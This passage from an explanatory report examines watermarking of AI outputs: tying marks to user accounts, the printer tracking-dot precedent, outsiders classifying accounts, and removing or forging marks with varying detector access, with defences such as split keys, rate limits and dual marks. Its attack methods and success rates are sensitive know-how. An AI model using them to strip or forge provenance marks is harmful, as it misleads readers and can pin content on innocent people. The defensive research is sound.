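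The hidden mark needs a fairly long prompt. Of 520 test questions, 358 were too short, so a language model had to lengthen them first. The hidden mark also changed the answers more. Their average similarity in meaning to answers from unmarked prompts was 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the bracketed mark. However, anyone can easily see and delete the bracketed mark.

To recognise the same person across their services, companies must all have that user's key. Recognising the person helps them control access and find faults. It would also let them combine their records about that person, even if each had previously known the person only under a separate account.

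### The precedent of printer dots

For years, many colour laser printers have put an account-like identifier on every page, a pattern of tiny yellow dots that shows which machine printed it. A team led by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, first decoded the pattern from one line of Xerox printers.

According to EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide*, these printers repeat a grid of 15 by 8 dot positions across the page. A dot stands for 1 and a gap for 0. The columns give the date, the time and the printer's serial number. Each serial number column holds two digits, so 00654321 is recorded as 00, 65, 43 and 21. An extra row and column help catch reading errors. Each column must contain an odd number of dots, so an even number means the reader has missed a dot or seen one too many.

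EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* reports that the US Secret Service admitted to a deal with selected printer manufacturers, ostensibly to catch counterfeiters. The people who bought these printers had no part in the deal. Xerox had indicated that only the Secret Service could read the code. The agency said it used the information only in counterfeiting investigations, but EFF pointed out that no law prevented the government from abusing it.

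Outsiders decoded printer tracking dots by comparing printouts. EFF's supporters sent in test pages from their own printers, and the team looked for similarities and differences between the dots. Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots* reports that the team also printed the same page repeatedly on one machine. The right side of the dot grid, which contained the serial number, stayed the same, while the parts that recorded the time changed gradually.

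EFF's Seth Schoen could tell whether two pages came from the same printer, and which one was older, without knowing who owned the printer. Similarly, someone with unlabelled account keys can link two texts to the same account without knowing the customer's name.

In 2017, the news site The Intercept published a scan of a secret report from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in which the dots were readable. Security consultant Robert Graham decoded them with EFF's tool. The dots gave the serial number 29535218 and a printing time of 6:20 a.m. on 9 May 2017, and other people who tried the tool got the same result (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2017). The serial number identified only the printer, but Graham said in Fortune (2017) that the NSA almost certainly had a record of who had used it. That record would serve the same purpose as a provider's key mapping.

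In this case, the search warrant request, quoted by the security company Bitdefender, describes an ordinary check of logs. Six people had printed the report, and a search of their desk computers showed that one of them, Reality Winner, had been in email contact with the news outlet. The national security blog emptywheel found nothing in the official record to show that the NSA had used the dots. People still often cite the case as proof that the dots exposed Winner as the source of the leak. TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018), for example, states that they reportedly led to her identification and conviction.

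The NSA controlled both the printers and the computers, so its own logs may have been enough to find the source. But anyone who downloaded the scan could learn from the dots which machine had printed the report and when, without access to those logs.

Other manufacturers' codes did not stay secret either. At TU Dresden, Timo Richter and Stephan Escher examined 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers and found several previously unknown patterns. They built an app that decodes the dots and can scramble them to hide the source.

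The dots were easier to break than a keyed watermark because they relied on a secret layout instead of a secret key. Once EFF published the layout, anyone could read the dots on any page from those Xerox printers, past or future. An outsider who knows how a keyed watermark works still can't read it without the key, and would have to learn to recognise an account's pattern from examples of its outputs.

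## Can an outsider without keys or a detector recognise an account's outputs?

An external observer, who has no keys, detector or key mapping, might still learn to recognise an account's watermark from examples, much as EFF's team worked out the printer dots by comparing pages.

Suppose a columnist drafts her articles with a chatbot, and the provider has given her account its own key. An outsider collects her articles and those of other authors who use the same chatbot, and trains a classifier to predict each text's author. If the classifier then names the columnist as the author of an anonymous blog post, her account may have generated the post.

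This can work only if the key leaves a pattern that a classifier can learn and the account had the same key when it generated the articles and the post. The labels also have to be right. A byline shows who published a text but not which account generated it, and the columnist may have two accounts or share one with colleagues.

Labelled outputs are easier to get when the account belongs to a company. If a provider ties a key to each business customer, anyone can question a shop's public chatbot and collect thousands of answers that certainly came from the shop's account.

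### What a classifier can pick up

In the green-list method with one preceding token as context, the key determines which tokens are green after any given token, so each account has its own set of favoured token pairs. If green tokens hold half the probability before watermarking, δ = 2 makes each green token about 1.8 times as likely as before and each red one about a quarter as likely.

A pair of words that would normally appear once in 1,000 tokens appears about 1,400 times in 4,000 texts of 200 tokens each if the account's key makes it green, and about 190 times if the key makes it red. The difference is visible even in 100 texts, with roughly 35 appearances against 5. But most pairs are far rarer. A pair that would normally appear once in 100,000 tokens appears about 14 times in 4,000 texts if it is green and twice if it is red, and probably not at all in 100 texts. A short anonymous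 post contains many of these rarer pairs, so an outsider needs a lot of labelled text to make use of them.

Tree-Ring leaves a different kind of pattern, since every image from an account has the same rings in its starting noise.

### The test with 16 accounts

Aremu and colleagues tried this on simulated accounts, in groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16. They generated text with Qwen2.5-14B, watermarked using the green-list method with a one-token context and δ = 2, and images with Stable Diffusion v2.1, watermarked using Tree-Ring. To classify the text they used BERT-Base, a small language model, and to classify the images they used CLIP-RN50, an image-recognition network. They trained each classifier on between 100 and 4,000 labelled outputs per account, then tested it on identifying which account produced each new output, using 100 per account. The accounts again shared one pool of prompts, and no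 prompt appeared in both training and testing.

With 16 accounts, a random guess is right 6.25% of the time. The outsider's text classifier was right 11.3% of the time after training on 100 texts per account, and 73.0% after training on 4,000. The correct account was among its top three guesses for 90.0% of texts, compared with 18.75% by chance. For images, accuracy rose faster with more training examples and reached 91.0% at 4,000 per account. In the same study, observers with the keys attributed at least 96% of outputs.

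Aremu and colleagues ran two controls to check whether the classifier had succeeded because of the keys or for some other reason, such as an accidental difference between the 16 sets of outputs. In one, they switched off the watermark but kept the account labels. In the other, they marked every account's outputs with the same key. Accuracy was close to chance in both.

In the control without a watermark, the prompts and the model's ordinary output did not reveal the account. In the shared-key control, adding a watermark did not reveal it either. The model, prompts and settings were otherwise the same, so the differences between the accounts' keys must have caused the high accuracy.

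For images, the accounts' Tree-Ring keys again differed in both settings and secret values, and the shared-key control removed both differences. The different settings may account for some or even most of the 91.0%. Nobody has measured how well an outsider could tell Tree-Ring accounts apart by their secret values alone.

The shared-key control resembles Claude's watermark, since Anthropic's description rules out a separate key for each customer. An outsider might learn to recognise Claude's text, but the watermark would not help them tell one customer from another. Sharing a key does not make customers anonymous, however, because real customers also differ in subject matter and style, which the experiment deliberately kept the same.

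### Looking for a single account

An outsider may want to recognise only one person's outputs. To test this, Aremu and colleagues picked one of the 16 text accounts at random and trained a classifier to separate its outputs from those of the other 15. They tested it on 100 texts from the target and 1,500 from the others. The classifier found all 100 and wrongly flagged 48 of the 1,500, a false positive rate of 3.2%.

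Its overall accuracy was 97.0%, but a classifier that always answered "not the target" would have been right 93.75% of the time while identifying none of the target's texts.

An outsider can trust a flag less when the target's texts are rarer. In the test, the target generated one text in 16, and 100 of the 148 flagged texts, or 68%, were the target's. If the target generated only one text in 1,000, then among 100,000 texts the classifier would flag the target's 100, but also 3.2% of the other 99,900, or about 3,200. Only about 3% of the flagged texts would be the target's.

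| Share of texts from the target | Share of flagged texts that are the target's |
|---|---|
| 1 in 16 (as in the test) | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 24% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% |

These figures assume the classifier would still find every text from the target and wrongly flag 3.2% of the rest. A flag could help an outsider decide which texts to read first, but on a large platform it would be very poor evidence against anyone.

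Several posts from the same anonymous blog might be stronger evidence than one. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) describes marks that are too weak to identify any single text but still let a key holder estimate how many texts in a large collection carry them. An outsider can also combine weak signals. If the classifier's errors were independent, it would flag all three posts on only about one in 30,000 unrelated blogs. Even if the target wrote only one blog in 1,000, about 97% of the blogs with three flagged posts would then be the target's.

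But the errors may well not be independent. Two keys can happen to favour many of the same common word pairs, and the classifier would then keep flagging the same innocent account. Aremu and colleagues give only the total of 48 wrong flags, which could have come from all 15 accounts or mostly from one or two. They did not test combining several anonymous texts.

### How far the result reaches

In the 16-account test, every text came from an account in the classifier's training data. The classifier had to assign each text to one of those accounts, so it would have misattributed a text from any other account. The single-target test allowed the answer "someone else", but the training data included examples from all 15 other accounts. Neither test included an unfamiliar account, and no test used more than 16 accounts, so the results do not show how well the classifier would work on a service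 with millions of users.

The best results also required 4,000 labelled outputs per account, or 64,000 in total. Someone who published one AI-generated text a day would need 11 years to reach 4,000. A marketing agency or a public chatbot could do it much sooner, but most individuals never publish nearly that many under their own name. An outsider might be able to group texts by key without any labels, but Aremu and colleagues leave this to future work.

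They also did not test edited outputs. A columnist who rewrites her drafts weakens the pattern in the articles that an outsider trains on, and paraphrasing the anonymous post would weaken it there too. Changing the sampling settings or editing an image might also weaken the pattern.

The choice of watermark probably matters even more. Aremu and colleagues tested one text method, with a context of one token, the shortest that still lets the green list change from word to word. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows only 50,000 one-token contexts, and the common ones recur constantly. The same vocabulary allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token contexts, most of which an outsider would never see twice.

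Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) found evidence that watermarks are harder to learn when they depend on more preceding tokens. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, they trained a language model on 640,000 watermarked texts to see whether it would produce the watermark by itself. When the green lists depended on one preceding token, the detector nearly always scored the trained model's text above human writing. With two preceding tokens, it did so about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With Aaronson's Gumbel-max method and four preceding tokens, it did so about 65% of the time.

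The longer contexts therefore weakened the learned signal but did not remove it, and Gu and colleagues found that more training data strengthened it. They used one key at a time and taught a model to write a watermark, which is a different task from telling accounts apart. Their results still suggest that the 73.0% comes from an unusually easy case.

SynthID-Text also uses four preceding tokens, but nobody has published a test of whether an outsider could tell accounts apart if each had its own SynthID-Text key.

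### Would a less visible watermark prevent this?

Aremu and colleagues suggest that distribution-preserving and undetectable watermarks would make it harder for outsiders to identify accounts, because these marks leave less of a pattern to learn. They did not test this, and the two types of watermark offer very different protection.

A distribution-preserving watermark leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged only on average over all keys, but an account has one key, and an outsider may see many of its outputs. In Gaussian Shading, for example, an image watermark, the key fixes which numbers in the starting noise are positive and which are negative. Every combination of signs is equally likely when the provider draws the key, so any single image looks as if it came from ordinary random noise, but all images made with the same key share the same signs. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An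 Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, generated several such images of a rose breaking through ice, and the flower appeared in the same place every time.

Text watermarks have a similar weakness. Christ and colleagues say Aaronson's guarantee holds only while no two outputs share a passage of a certain length. *TextSeal2* (2026), which presents a newer text watermark, accordingly lists two separate requirements: preserving the model's distribution and keeping answers varied under a fixed key.

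The tests in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* detected several distribution-preserving watermarks besides SynthID-Text, at an estimated cost of less than $3 per model. They show that a model has a watermark, but not which account generated a text. They also require carefully chosen prompts, which an outsider cannot send through someone else's private account.

Undetectable watermarks have a much stronger guarantee. Under Christ and colleagues' definition, an outsider with all the answers they could feasibly collect can do at most negligibly better than guessing whether the model is watermarked. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, prove such a guarantee, under standard cryptographic assumptions, for a text watermark that also survives some editing.

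The definition concerns a single key, but if accounts' keys are independent, it also implies that the watermarks don't noticeably help an outsider tell the accounts apart. If replacing one account's watermarked outputs with unmarked ones noticeably changed a classifier's accuracy at naming the right account, the classifier could serve as a test for that account's watermark, which the definition rules out. The same applies as each further account's outputs are replaced, so the classifier is about as accurate with the watermarks as in the control without them.

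With N accounts, the watermarks can therefore raise the classifier's accuracy by at most N times the advantage the definition allows for one key. If that advantage is one in a billion, the watermarks of a million accounts raise accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The classifier could still recognise an account by its usual topics and writing style.

In theory, then, an undetectable watermark blocks this route. Gunn and colleagues came closest to testing this experimentally. They trained an image classifier on 7,500 pictures marked with one key and 7,500 marked with another. The classifier told the two keys apart perfectly on new pictures for every other watermark they tested, but with their own undetectable watermark it eventually memorised the training pictures and was right only 50% of the time on new ones, no better than chance.

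Their watermark also sets the signs of the starting noise, but it uses a new combination for every image. Combinations made with the same key follow hidden rules that the key reveals, but look random without it.

This result covers only two keys, and a better method might succeed where the classifier failed. Gunn and colleagues say that undetectability "is not guaranteed against motivated adversaries" at the settings they used. Stricter settings would help but make the mark less robust to edits. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* that the underlying code falls short of its claimed security at every practical size, for both text and images.

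Undetectable text watermarks are further from practical use. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* describes Christ and colleagues' original scheme as not yet practical. The paper also reports tests of a variant of Aaronson's method that borrows some of their ideas, which was harder to notice but carried a weaker mark. In *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, Wang and Shang (2025) present a practical scheme and a separate one with a formal guarantee of undetectability.

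Even a perfect undetectable watermark would stop only outsiders, since the account-tracing method of Cohen and colleagues is itself built on such marks.

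## Does opening a detector make the watermark easier to remove or forge?

The outsiders in these tests had no access to a detector. The usual argument for denying them access is that they could use a detector's answers to check their attempts to remove or forge a watermark. Someone removing a watermark could keep changing the text until the detector no longer flagged it, and someone forging one in text the model never generated could check whether the detector flagged it.

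A closed detector doesn't prevent either attack, though. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove Claude's mark completely, but that a rewrite replacing every word will. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes a trade-off between preventing removal and preventing forgery. Text marks that survive heavy editing also survive edits that change what the text says, so an attacker can add new claims to a text that still carries a genuine mark. Techniques that nobody can forge, such as signed metadata, are easy to remove.

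In October 2026, Milis and colleagues measured how much an open detector adds to the risks that exist without one.

### Success rates at each level of access

The open model Qwen2.5-7B answered 1,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of open-ended questions and answers from Reddit. The removal tests used these watermarked answers, which averaged about 360 tokens. The forgery tests used 1,000 human-written answers from the same collection, which averaged 220 tokens. The detector's threshold allowed a false positive rate of one in 1,000.

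The simulated attackers had one of four levels of access to the detector: none, a yes-or-no verdict, a p-value for the whole text, or a score for every token. They either rephrased the text or replaced about 10% of its words. An attempt succeeded if the detector then gave the wrong answer. The table shows the success rates for two watermarks, each with a single key.

| Goal and type of change | Watermark | No access | Yes-or-no verdict | Token scores |
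|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | Gumbel-max | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by rephrasing | Green-list | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100.0% |
| Removal by word edits | Gumbel-max | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Removal by word edits | Green-list | 8.6% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | Gumbel-max | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | Green-list | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
| Forgery by word edits | Gumbel-max | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
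| Forgery by word edits | Green-list | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

Rephrasing removed most watermarks even when the attacker had no detector. Seeing the detector's verdict raised the success rate by 6 to 11 percentage points, mainly because the attacker knew when to stop. Texts rewritten with access to the verdict also stayed slightly closer to the originals than texts rewritten without it.

A yes-or-no verdict barely helps an attacker forge a watermark. Text that falls short of the threshold gets the same "no" however close it is, so the attacker can't tell which changes are working. Token scores show which changes are working, and access to them raised the success rate of forgery by rephrasing, from 0.4% to 78.6% in the green-list setting. Milis and colleagues conclude that a provider should not release a fully transparent detector.

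They give no separate success rates for the p-value, but argue that it is almost as risky as token scores, because an attacker can estimate the scores from p-values with at least twice as many queries. A draft of the EU's Code of Practice asked for tools that verify content "with confidence scores", PYMNTS reported. An exact score would reveal much more to an attacker than a plain verdict, but a score rounded to a few broad levels should reveal far less than an exact one.

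### What a closed detector still leaves open

The 70.4% in the table may understate how easily people can remove a mark without a detector. In another test without detector access, on a Gumbel-max watermark with two keys, the usual rewriting model removed the mark from 82.0% of the texts. Two other small models removed it from 98.5% and 99.1%, though they changed the texts more. A detector adds almost nothing for an attacker who accepts a thorough rewrite, but token scores help a lot if the attacker wants to keep nearly all the original wording.

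Forgers can also learn a watermark from a large collection of marked outputs, much as the outsiders in the previous section learned to recognise accounts. Their success again depends heavily on how many preceding tokens determine the pattern. Milis and colleagues could forge the mark on most texts without using a detector when the pattern depended on two tokens, but at most 3% of attempts succeeded when it depended on three, as in their main experiments. A provider worried about this kind of forgery therefore gets more protection from making the pattern depend on more tokens than from keeping the detector closed.

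All these tests used marks that show only whether the provider's model was involved. Marks that identify accounts would be easier to defeat because their thresholds are stricter. For example, a 400-token text with 260 green tokens scores z = 6.0. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, the threshold is about 3.1, and the text has to lose about 30 green tokens to fall below it. Picking out one account among a million takes a threshold of 5.61, so losing five green tokens would prevent attribution. The detector would still show that the provider's model was involved.

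The stricter threshold makes forgery harder because a forger would have to add about 57 green tokens, rather than 31, to an average unmarked text of that length. A detector that tested every account's key and returned a combined verdict would therefore mostly help customers who wanted to hide that a text came from their own account.

### Publishing one of two keys

As a compromise, Milis and colleagues propose that the provider mark each text with two keys and open a detector for only one. The idea of publishing part of a key goes back to a 1997 proposal by Frank Hartung and Bernd Girod for watermarking video.

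For each token, the sampler picks one of the two keys with equal probability and uses it to choose the token, so each key leaves about half the signal. The public detector tests the text with the public key. The provider also runs a private test that combines the scores under both keys, so an attacker who has fooled the public detector can't tell whether the text would also fool the private test.

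The provider then tests for tampering by comparing the two scores. Both keys influence about the same number of tokens, so their scores should be similar in an untouched text. An attacker who follows the public detector's feedback shifts the public score much more than the private one.

The earlier Gumbel-max example, with 200 choices between two equally likely tokens, shows why the provider needs both tests. The numbers for the attacked texts are invented.

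| 200-token text | Public score | Private score | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Marked and untouched | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Forged using the public detector | 300 | 200 | 250 | +100 |
| Mark removed using the public detector | 160 | 240 | 200 | −80 |

The forged text has the same average score as the genuine text, so the combined test cannot tell them apart. But the difference between the two scores normally varies by only about 20, and the forged text's difference of 100 is far outside that range. Similarly, the text whose mark the attacker removed has an average score typical of unmarked text, but its public score is suspiciously low.

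To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, the software swaps the "public" and "private" labels on the two scores of randomly chosen tokens and adds up the differences again, repeating this 50,000 times. In an untouched text the labels are interchangeable, so the real difference should look like the shuffled ones. If the combined test has found a mark, the software checks whether the public score is too high, which suggests forgery. If it has found none, the software checks whether the public score is too low, which suggests removal.

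The public detector is weaker than the private one because it uses only half the signal. It detected 91.0% of full-length marked answers, compared with 98.3% for the combined test. With only the first 100 tokens, it detected 24.6% and the combined test detected 57.7%.

The tampering test wrongly labelled 0.17% of 5,992 genuine marked texts as forged, close to the intended rate of 0.1%. The provider may also mistake an unmarked text for a marked one, or for one whose mark somebody has removed. Together, these two errors affect about 0.2% of unmarked texts.

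### Whether the liability is bounded

Milis and colleagues say the split "bounds the provider's liability". They mean that even the strongest attacks they tried got only partway past the private tests, and they don't claim to have proved forgery impossible. Publicly verifiable signatures aim for that stronger guarantee.

The results depend on whether the attacker knows about the private tests. In the table below, word edits change up to 20% of the text, and "aware" attackers try to keep the imbalance small enough to avoid detection.

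| Attack | Fools the public detector | Fools the combined test | Passes both private tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing, no access | 92.3% | 82.0% | 80.7% |
| Removal by rephrasing, token scores, unaware | 100% | 100% | 63.4% |
| Removal by rephrasing, token scores, aware | 100% | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| Forgery by word edits, token scores, unaware | 99.3% | 84.9% | 18.8% |
| Forgery by word edits, token scores, aware | 99.9% | 69.8% | 44.7% |

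The defence worked fairly well against unaware attackers. Detector access even made them less successful at removing the mark by rephrasing, because the tampering test caught more than a third of those attempts. Aware attackers did much better. They removed the mark more often than attackers without access did, with only slightly more change to the text, and the tampering test caught fewer than 1% of their attempts. When they forged the mark by editing words, up to 44.7% of their texts passed both private tests, more than twice the rate for unaware attackers.

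A 44.7% success rate hardly seems a tight bound, especially as a forger can try more than once. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate, the chance that at least one of three forged texts passed would be about 83%. The forger wouldn't know which text had passed, but might not need to. The 44.7% rate is also only the highest in these experiments, and a better attack could exceed it. The claim that tampering "stays detectable" holds for many forgeries but not all.

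The case for opening a detector is much stronger if it returns only a verdict. Forgery then succeeds almost only by chance. When attackers tried to remove the watermark by editing up to 20% of the text, those who could see the public detector's verdict got 72.6% of the texts past it. Only 4.3% passed both private tests, because the attackers stopped editing as soon as the verdict changed, which left most of the private signal in place. Blind attackers, who had no access to the detector and changed the full 20%, got 25.6% past both private tests. Attackers who kept editing after the verdict changed did better than those who stopped, but did not outperform blind attackers with the same limit.

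The tampering test caught none of these verdict-only attacks, because the edits weakened both keys' signals equally. All the protection came from the combined test, which is better at finding a watermark than the public test.

The private tests protect only people who can use them. If a provider published token scores, a reader who checked a forged article with the public detector would nearly always get a false "yes". The provider could correct this only if someone asked it to run the private tests. Milis and colleagues suggest giving the full detector to trusted partners, such as social media platforms, regulators and plagiarism checkers. This would bring back some of the unequal access that a public detector is meant to end.

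The defence also worked on green-list and SynthID-Text versions of the split, and on texts from two other models. When unaware attackers used token scores to edit words, an average of 17.8% of forgeries across 17 languages passed both tests. The rate for Pashto was 35.7%, based on only 56 texts. No provider is known to use the split in a public detector, so all these results come from simulated attacks.

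### What rate limits can do

Limiting queries helps most when the detector returns detailed scores. An attacker who uses p-values to guide a complete rewrite needs several queries for each token, so a text of 360 tokens takes thousands. A limit of 100 queries a day would make this very slow.

An attacker with a yes-or-no detector needs only one query to check each attempt at removing the watermark, and a few attempts may be enough. A query limit strict enough to prevent this would also stop a teacher from checking a class's essays. But the detector does less damage in this case, because its verdict raises the success rate of rephrasing by only a few percentage points.

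Daily limits on detector queries can also slow down a forger who tests unrelated texts until one passes by chance. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, this would take about 1,000 texts on average, or ten days at 100 a day. At a rate of one in 100 million, it would take about 100 million texts. A stricter threshold is therefore a stronger defence against this kind of forgery than a daily limit, although it makes the detector miss more marked texts.

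An attacker can get around a limit on detector queries by using several accounts. A limit also doesn't help against someone who rewrites the text without a detector or runs the detector on their own computer. Local use could matter in the EU because, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), providers that follow the Code must either host their detection tools in the EU or make it possible to run them locally. Anyone who runs a text detector locally can read the token scores it computes, even if the interface displays only "yes" or "no".

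The law also restricts how far providers can limit access. The EU Code gives regulators, journalists and certain other groups unlimited checks, so a provider would have to rely on vetting them. California lets providers impose "reasonable limitations on access" to their public detectors to address demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of their AI systems, according to the text in AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024). To limit queries for this reason, a provider would have to show that the removal or forgery of its marks was such a risk. According to the copy of the bill on LegiPlex, the tool must also be open to other software, which makes repeated queries easier to automate.

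Milis and colleagues also mention having the detector answer at random when a text scores close to the threshold. An attacker could then not tell exactly when the mark had disappeared, but honest users with a borderline text would also get a random answer. Nobody has tested how well this method would work for text watermarks.

### Images and audio

Public detectors for images and audio already give attackers some feedback. When OpenAI's tool finds no mark, it gives no firm conclusion about where the file came from, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). That caution is sensible for ordinary users, but an attacker can still learn from the result that the tool no longer finds the mark.

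Google's segment-by-segment results for video and audio give an attacker more feedback than a single verdict for the whole file, but much less than a score for every small part.

The success rates for text may not carry over to these media. To change a text, an attacker has to replace whole words, which readers may notice. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a change to an image can mislead a detector even when it is too small to see. Feedback from a detector might therefore help an attacker more with images than with text. The success rate of forgery using only yes-or-no verdicts, which was low for text, might also be higher for images.

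Gowal and colleagues designed Google's image watermark with such attacks in mind. They trained the detector to resist many kinds of edits and made the mark depend on the picture, so that a mark copied from one image should not work on another. They consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks through a query service too expensive on a large scale, partly by limiting the number of queries per second.

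The SynthID-Image paper's results for the partner version, SynthID-O, cover common edits such as cropping and compression, so they don't show how much the public detector helps an attacker. The paper says its conclusions about threats should also apply to audio, but its tests cover only images.

People can also remove image marks without feedback from a detector. *MarkNull* (2026) reports that several attacks defeated SynthID in a test of 20 images from a Google model. The test used Gemini's check only to score the results. The sample is too small to give a reliable success rate, but the results suggest that closing the public detector would not fully protect these marks.

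Releasing the detector's software would be riskier than offering detection through a website. Gowal and colleagues say that releasing it makes the watermark particularly easy to remove and makes forgery the more important threat. An open detector could also help someone attack related systems that the provider has kept closed.

Attackers may also try to change the embedded message, which is a separate goal from removing or forging the watermark. SynthID-O can carry 136 bits, far more than an account number needs, and companies that share the system need different messages to tell their customers' marks apart. If the message were an account number, changing it could shift the blame to someone else. Google's public page does not show the message, so an attacker can't use it to check directly whether the change worked, as they could with a detector that displayed account numbers.

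A provider can defend against forgery by storing a fingerprint of every image it generates and accepting a mark only if the image also matches a stored fingerprint. This requires keeping records of customers' images, at least for a time. The provider can also update a detector on its own servers when a new attack appears, but it can't change the marks in images that people have already shared.

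## When an output is traced to an account, what has been shown?

A detector match links a text to a key. To hold a person responsible for the text, an investigator has to establish five things: the mark is present, nobody forged it, the text still says what the model wrote, the key belongs to the named account, and the account holder made the request. If each is 95% certain given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 77%.

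### Is the mark really present?

To avoid naming someone by chance, a tracing system needs a strict threshold and the option of naming nobody. *TRACEMARK* (2026), a method for tracing an edited image to the user who requested the edit, always picks one of the registered users, even if the image has no mark. The paper says that wider use would require a rule for rejecting unmarked images.

The best evidence at this step is a high score on a long text. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a guarantee for innocent users. In its scheme, the probability that an innocent account's key would have produced a given text equals the probability that the unmarked model would have written it. The decoder names an account only if this probability is low enough. To keep the overall error rate at 1% with a million accounts, the probability must be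 below one in 100 million, which a text can reach with as few as 27 choices between two equally likely words.

This method needs far less text than the green-list method, but its guarantee covers only chance matches, and its decoder needs the text exactly as the model wrote it. Li, Gao and colleagues leave edited text as an open problem. They also prove that some texts are long enough to show that a model wrote them but too short to identify the user.

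### Could someone have forged it?

Anyone who has an account's key can put the account's mark on any text. Without the key, a forger has to learn from collected outputs which words the mark favours. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) simulated forgers who tried to put a provider's mark on harmful text. When the forgers had 100 marked samples, at most 9% of attempts succeeded, but with 10,000 samples up to 79% did.

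If each account has its own key, a forger needs samples of output from the victim's account, so a company with a public chatbot is an easier target than a private person. If all accounts share a key and the watermark carries an account number, forgers can collect samples from their own accounts. *Pin It on Anyone* (2026) shows that someone without the key can make a decoder return an innocent user's number.

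Aremu, Hussein and colleagues propose a defence against forged watermarks in which the provider picks one of several secret keys at random for each answer. A forger who learns from many answers tends to reproduce the patterns of more than one key, and the detector accepts a text as genuine only if exactly one key matches. With four keys, the forgery success rate fell from 64–87% to 15–26% for forgers who estimated the pattern statistically, and to 1–6% for forgers who trained a model on the answers.

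In theory, if each of four keys matches a forged text independently with the same probability p, exactly one matches with probability 4p(1 − p)³. This is highest when p is one quarter, which limits the forger's success rate to about 42%. The limit no longer holds if the forger can sort the samples by key. Forgers who knew which key had marked each training sample succeeded up to 65% of the time. Those who had to guess succeeded up to 62% of the time on the weakest watermark tested.

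The defence has drawbacks. With four keys, the detector rejected about 3% of genuine texts. A user who joins passages from several answers may also produce a text that matches two keys, so Aremu, Hussein and colleagues recommend that a provider review such texts instead of treating them as forgeries. Using more keys can also make a mark easier to remove. *No free lunch in LLM watermarking* (Pang, 2024) reports tests in which attackers who could compare answers marked with more than seven keys removed the mark over 97% of the time.

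This design protects the provider's mark but not the marks of individual accounts. To protect those too, a provider could give each account its own set of four keys, though nobody has tested this version. A million accounts would then have four million keys, and the average text length needed in the green-list example would rise from about 350 tokens to 380.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, look for traces that forgers leave. A forger knows the favoured words only for phrases that appeared in the samples, so a forged text carries a stronger mark in common phrases than in rare ones. The mark in genuine text can also vary with how common a phrase is, so the provider has its own model continue the opening of the suspicious text and compares the continuation with the suspicious text.

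With a 1% false-alarm rate, the tests detected 16–62% of forgeries at 500 tokens, 37–93% at 1,000 and at least 91% at 3,000. A provider can combine several texts from one source to reach these lengths. For a single short text, passing the test is very weak evidence that the mark is genuine. The tests are also no use if the key has leaked, and Gloaguen and colleagues expect that a forger who adapted to the tests might avoid leaving such traces.

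### Does the text still say what the model wrote?

Suppose a manager has a chatbot write a letter that includes the sentence "I did not approve the payment". A colleague deletes "not" and forwards the letter. The manager's genuine mark is still in the text, but the letter now contains a confession that neither the manager nor the model wrote. Researchers call this *piggyback spoofing*. The attacker needs one marked text and doesn't have to know the key.

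The attack works because providers want a mark to survive editing. The earlier 400-token text scores 6.0. If the green list depends on one preceding token, replacing a word affects the score of that word and the next one. Replacing ten words therefore removes about three green tokens on average and lowers the score to 5.7, which is still enough to pick out one account among a million. Qu and colleagues prove that their embedded message survives an average of 17 changed tokens in a paragraph. This robustness has the same drawback, since any of those changes could reverse the paragraph's meaning.

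Pang had GPT-4 make watermarked text inaccurate or reverse its meaning by changing fewer than three words in a sentence. The detector still flagged 94% of the results. In one example, the edits changed two numbers and described the early computer ENIAC as 1,000 times slower than other calculators instead of 1,000 times faster. The z-score fell only from 4.93 to 4.36, still above the threshold of 4. Pang concludes that robust watermarks are "not suitable as proof of content authenticity alone".

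A mark that broke at the slightest edit would expose such changes, but it would be useless for tracing edited text. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, therefore put two marks into every token. The robust mark depends on one preceding token and the fragile mark on the entire text up to that point. If someone replaces the 50th token of a 200-token text, the robust mark is disturbed at two positions and the fragile mark at 151. The detector then reports one of three results:

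| Robust mark | Fragile mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | Intact |
| Found | Not found | Tampered |
| Not found | Not read | No watermark |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, this method caught 89.5–100% of altered texts, while the four single-mark methods tested each caught at most 23.1%. The best-known, a version of SynthID-Text, caught at most 13%. The robust mark still identified 79–92% of paraphrased texts as coming from the model.

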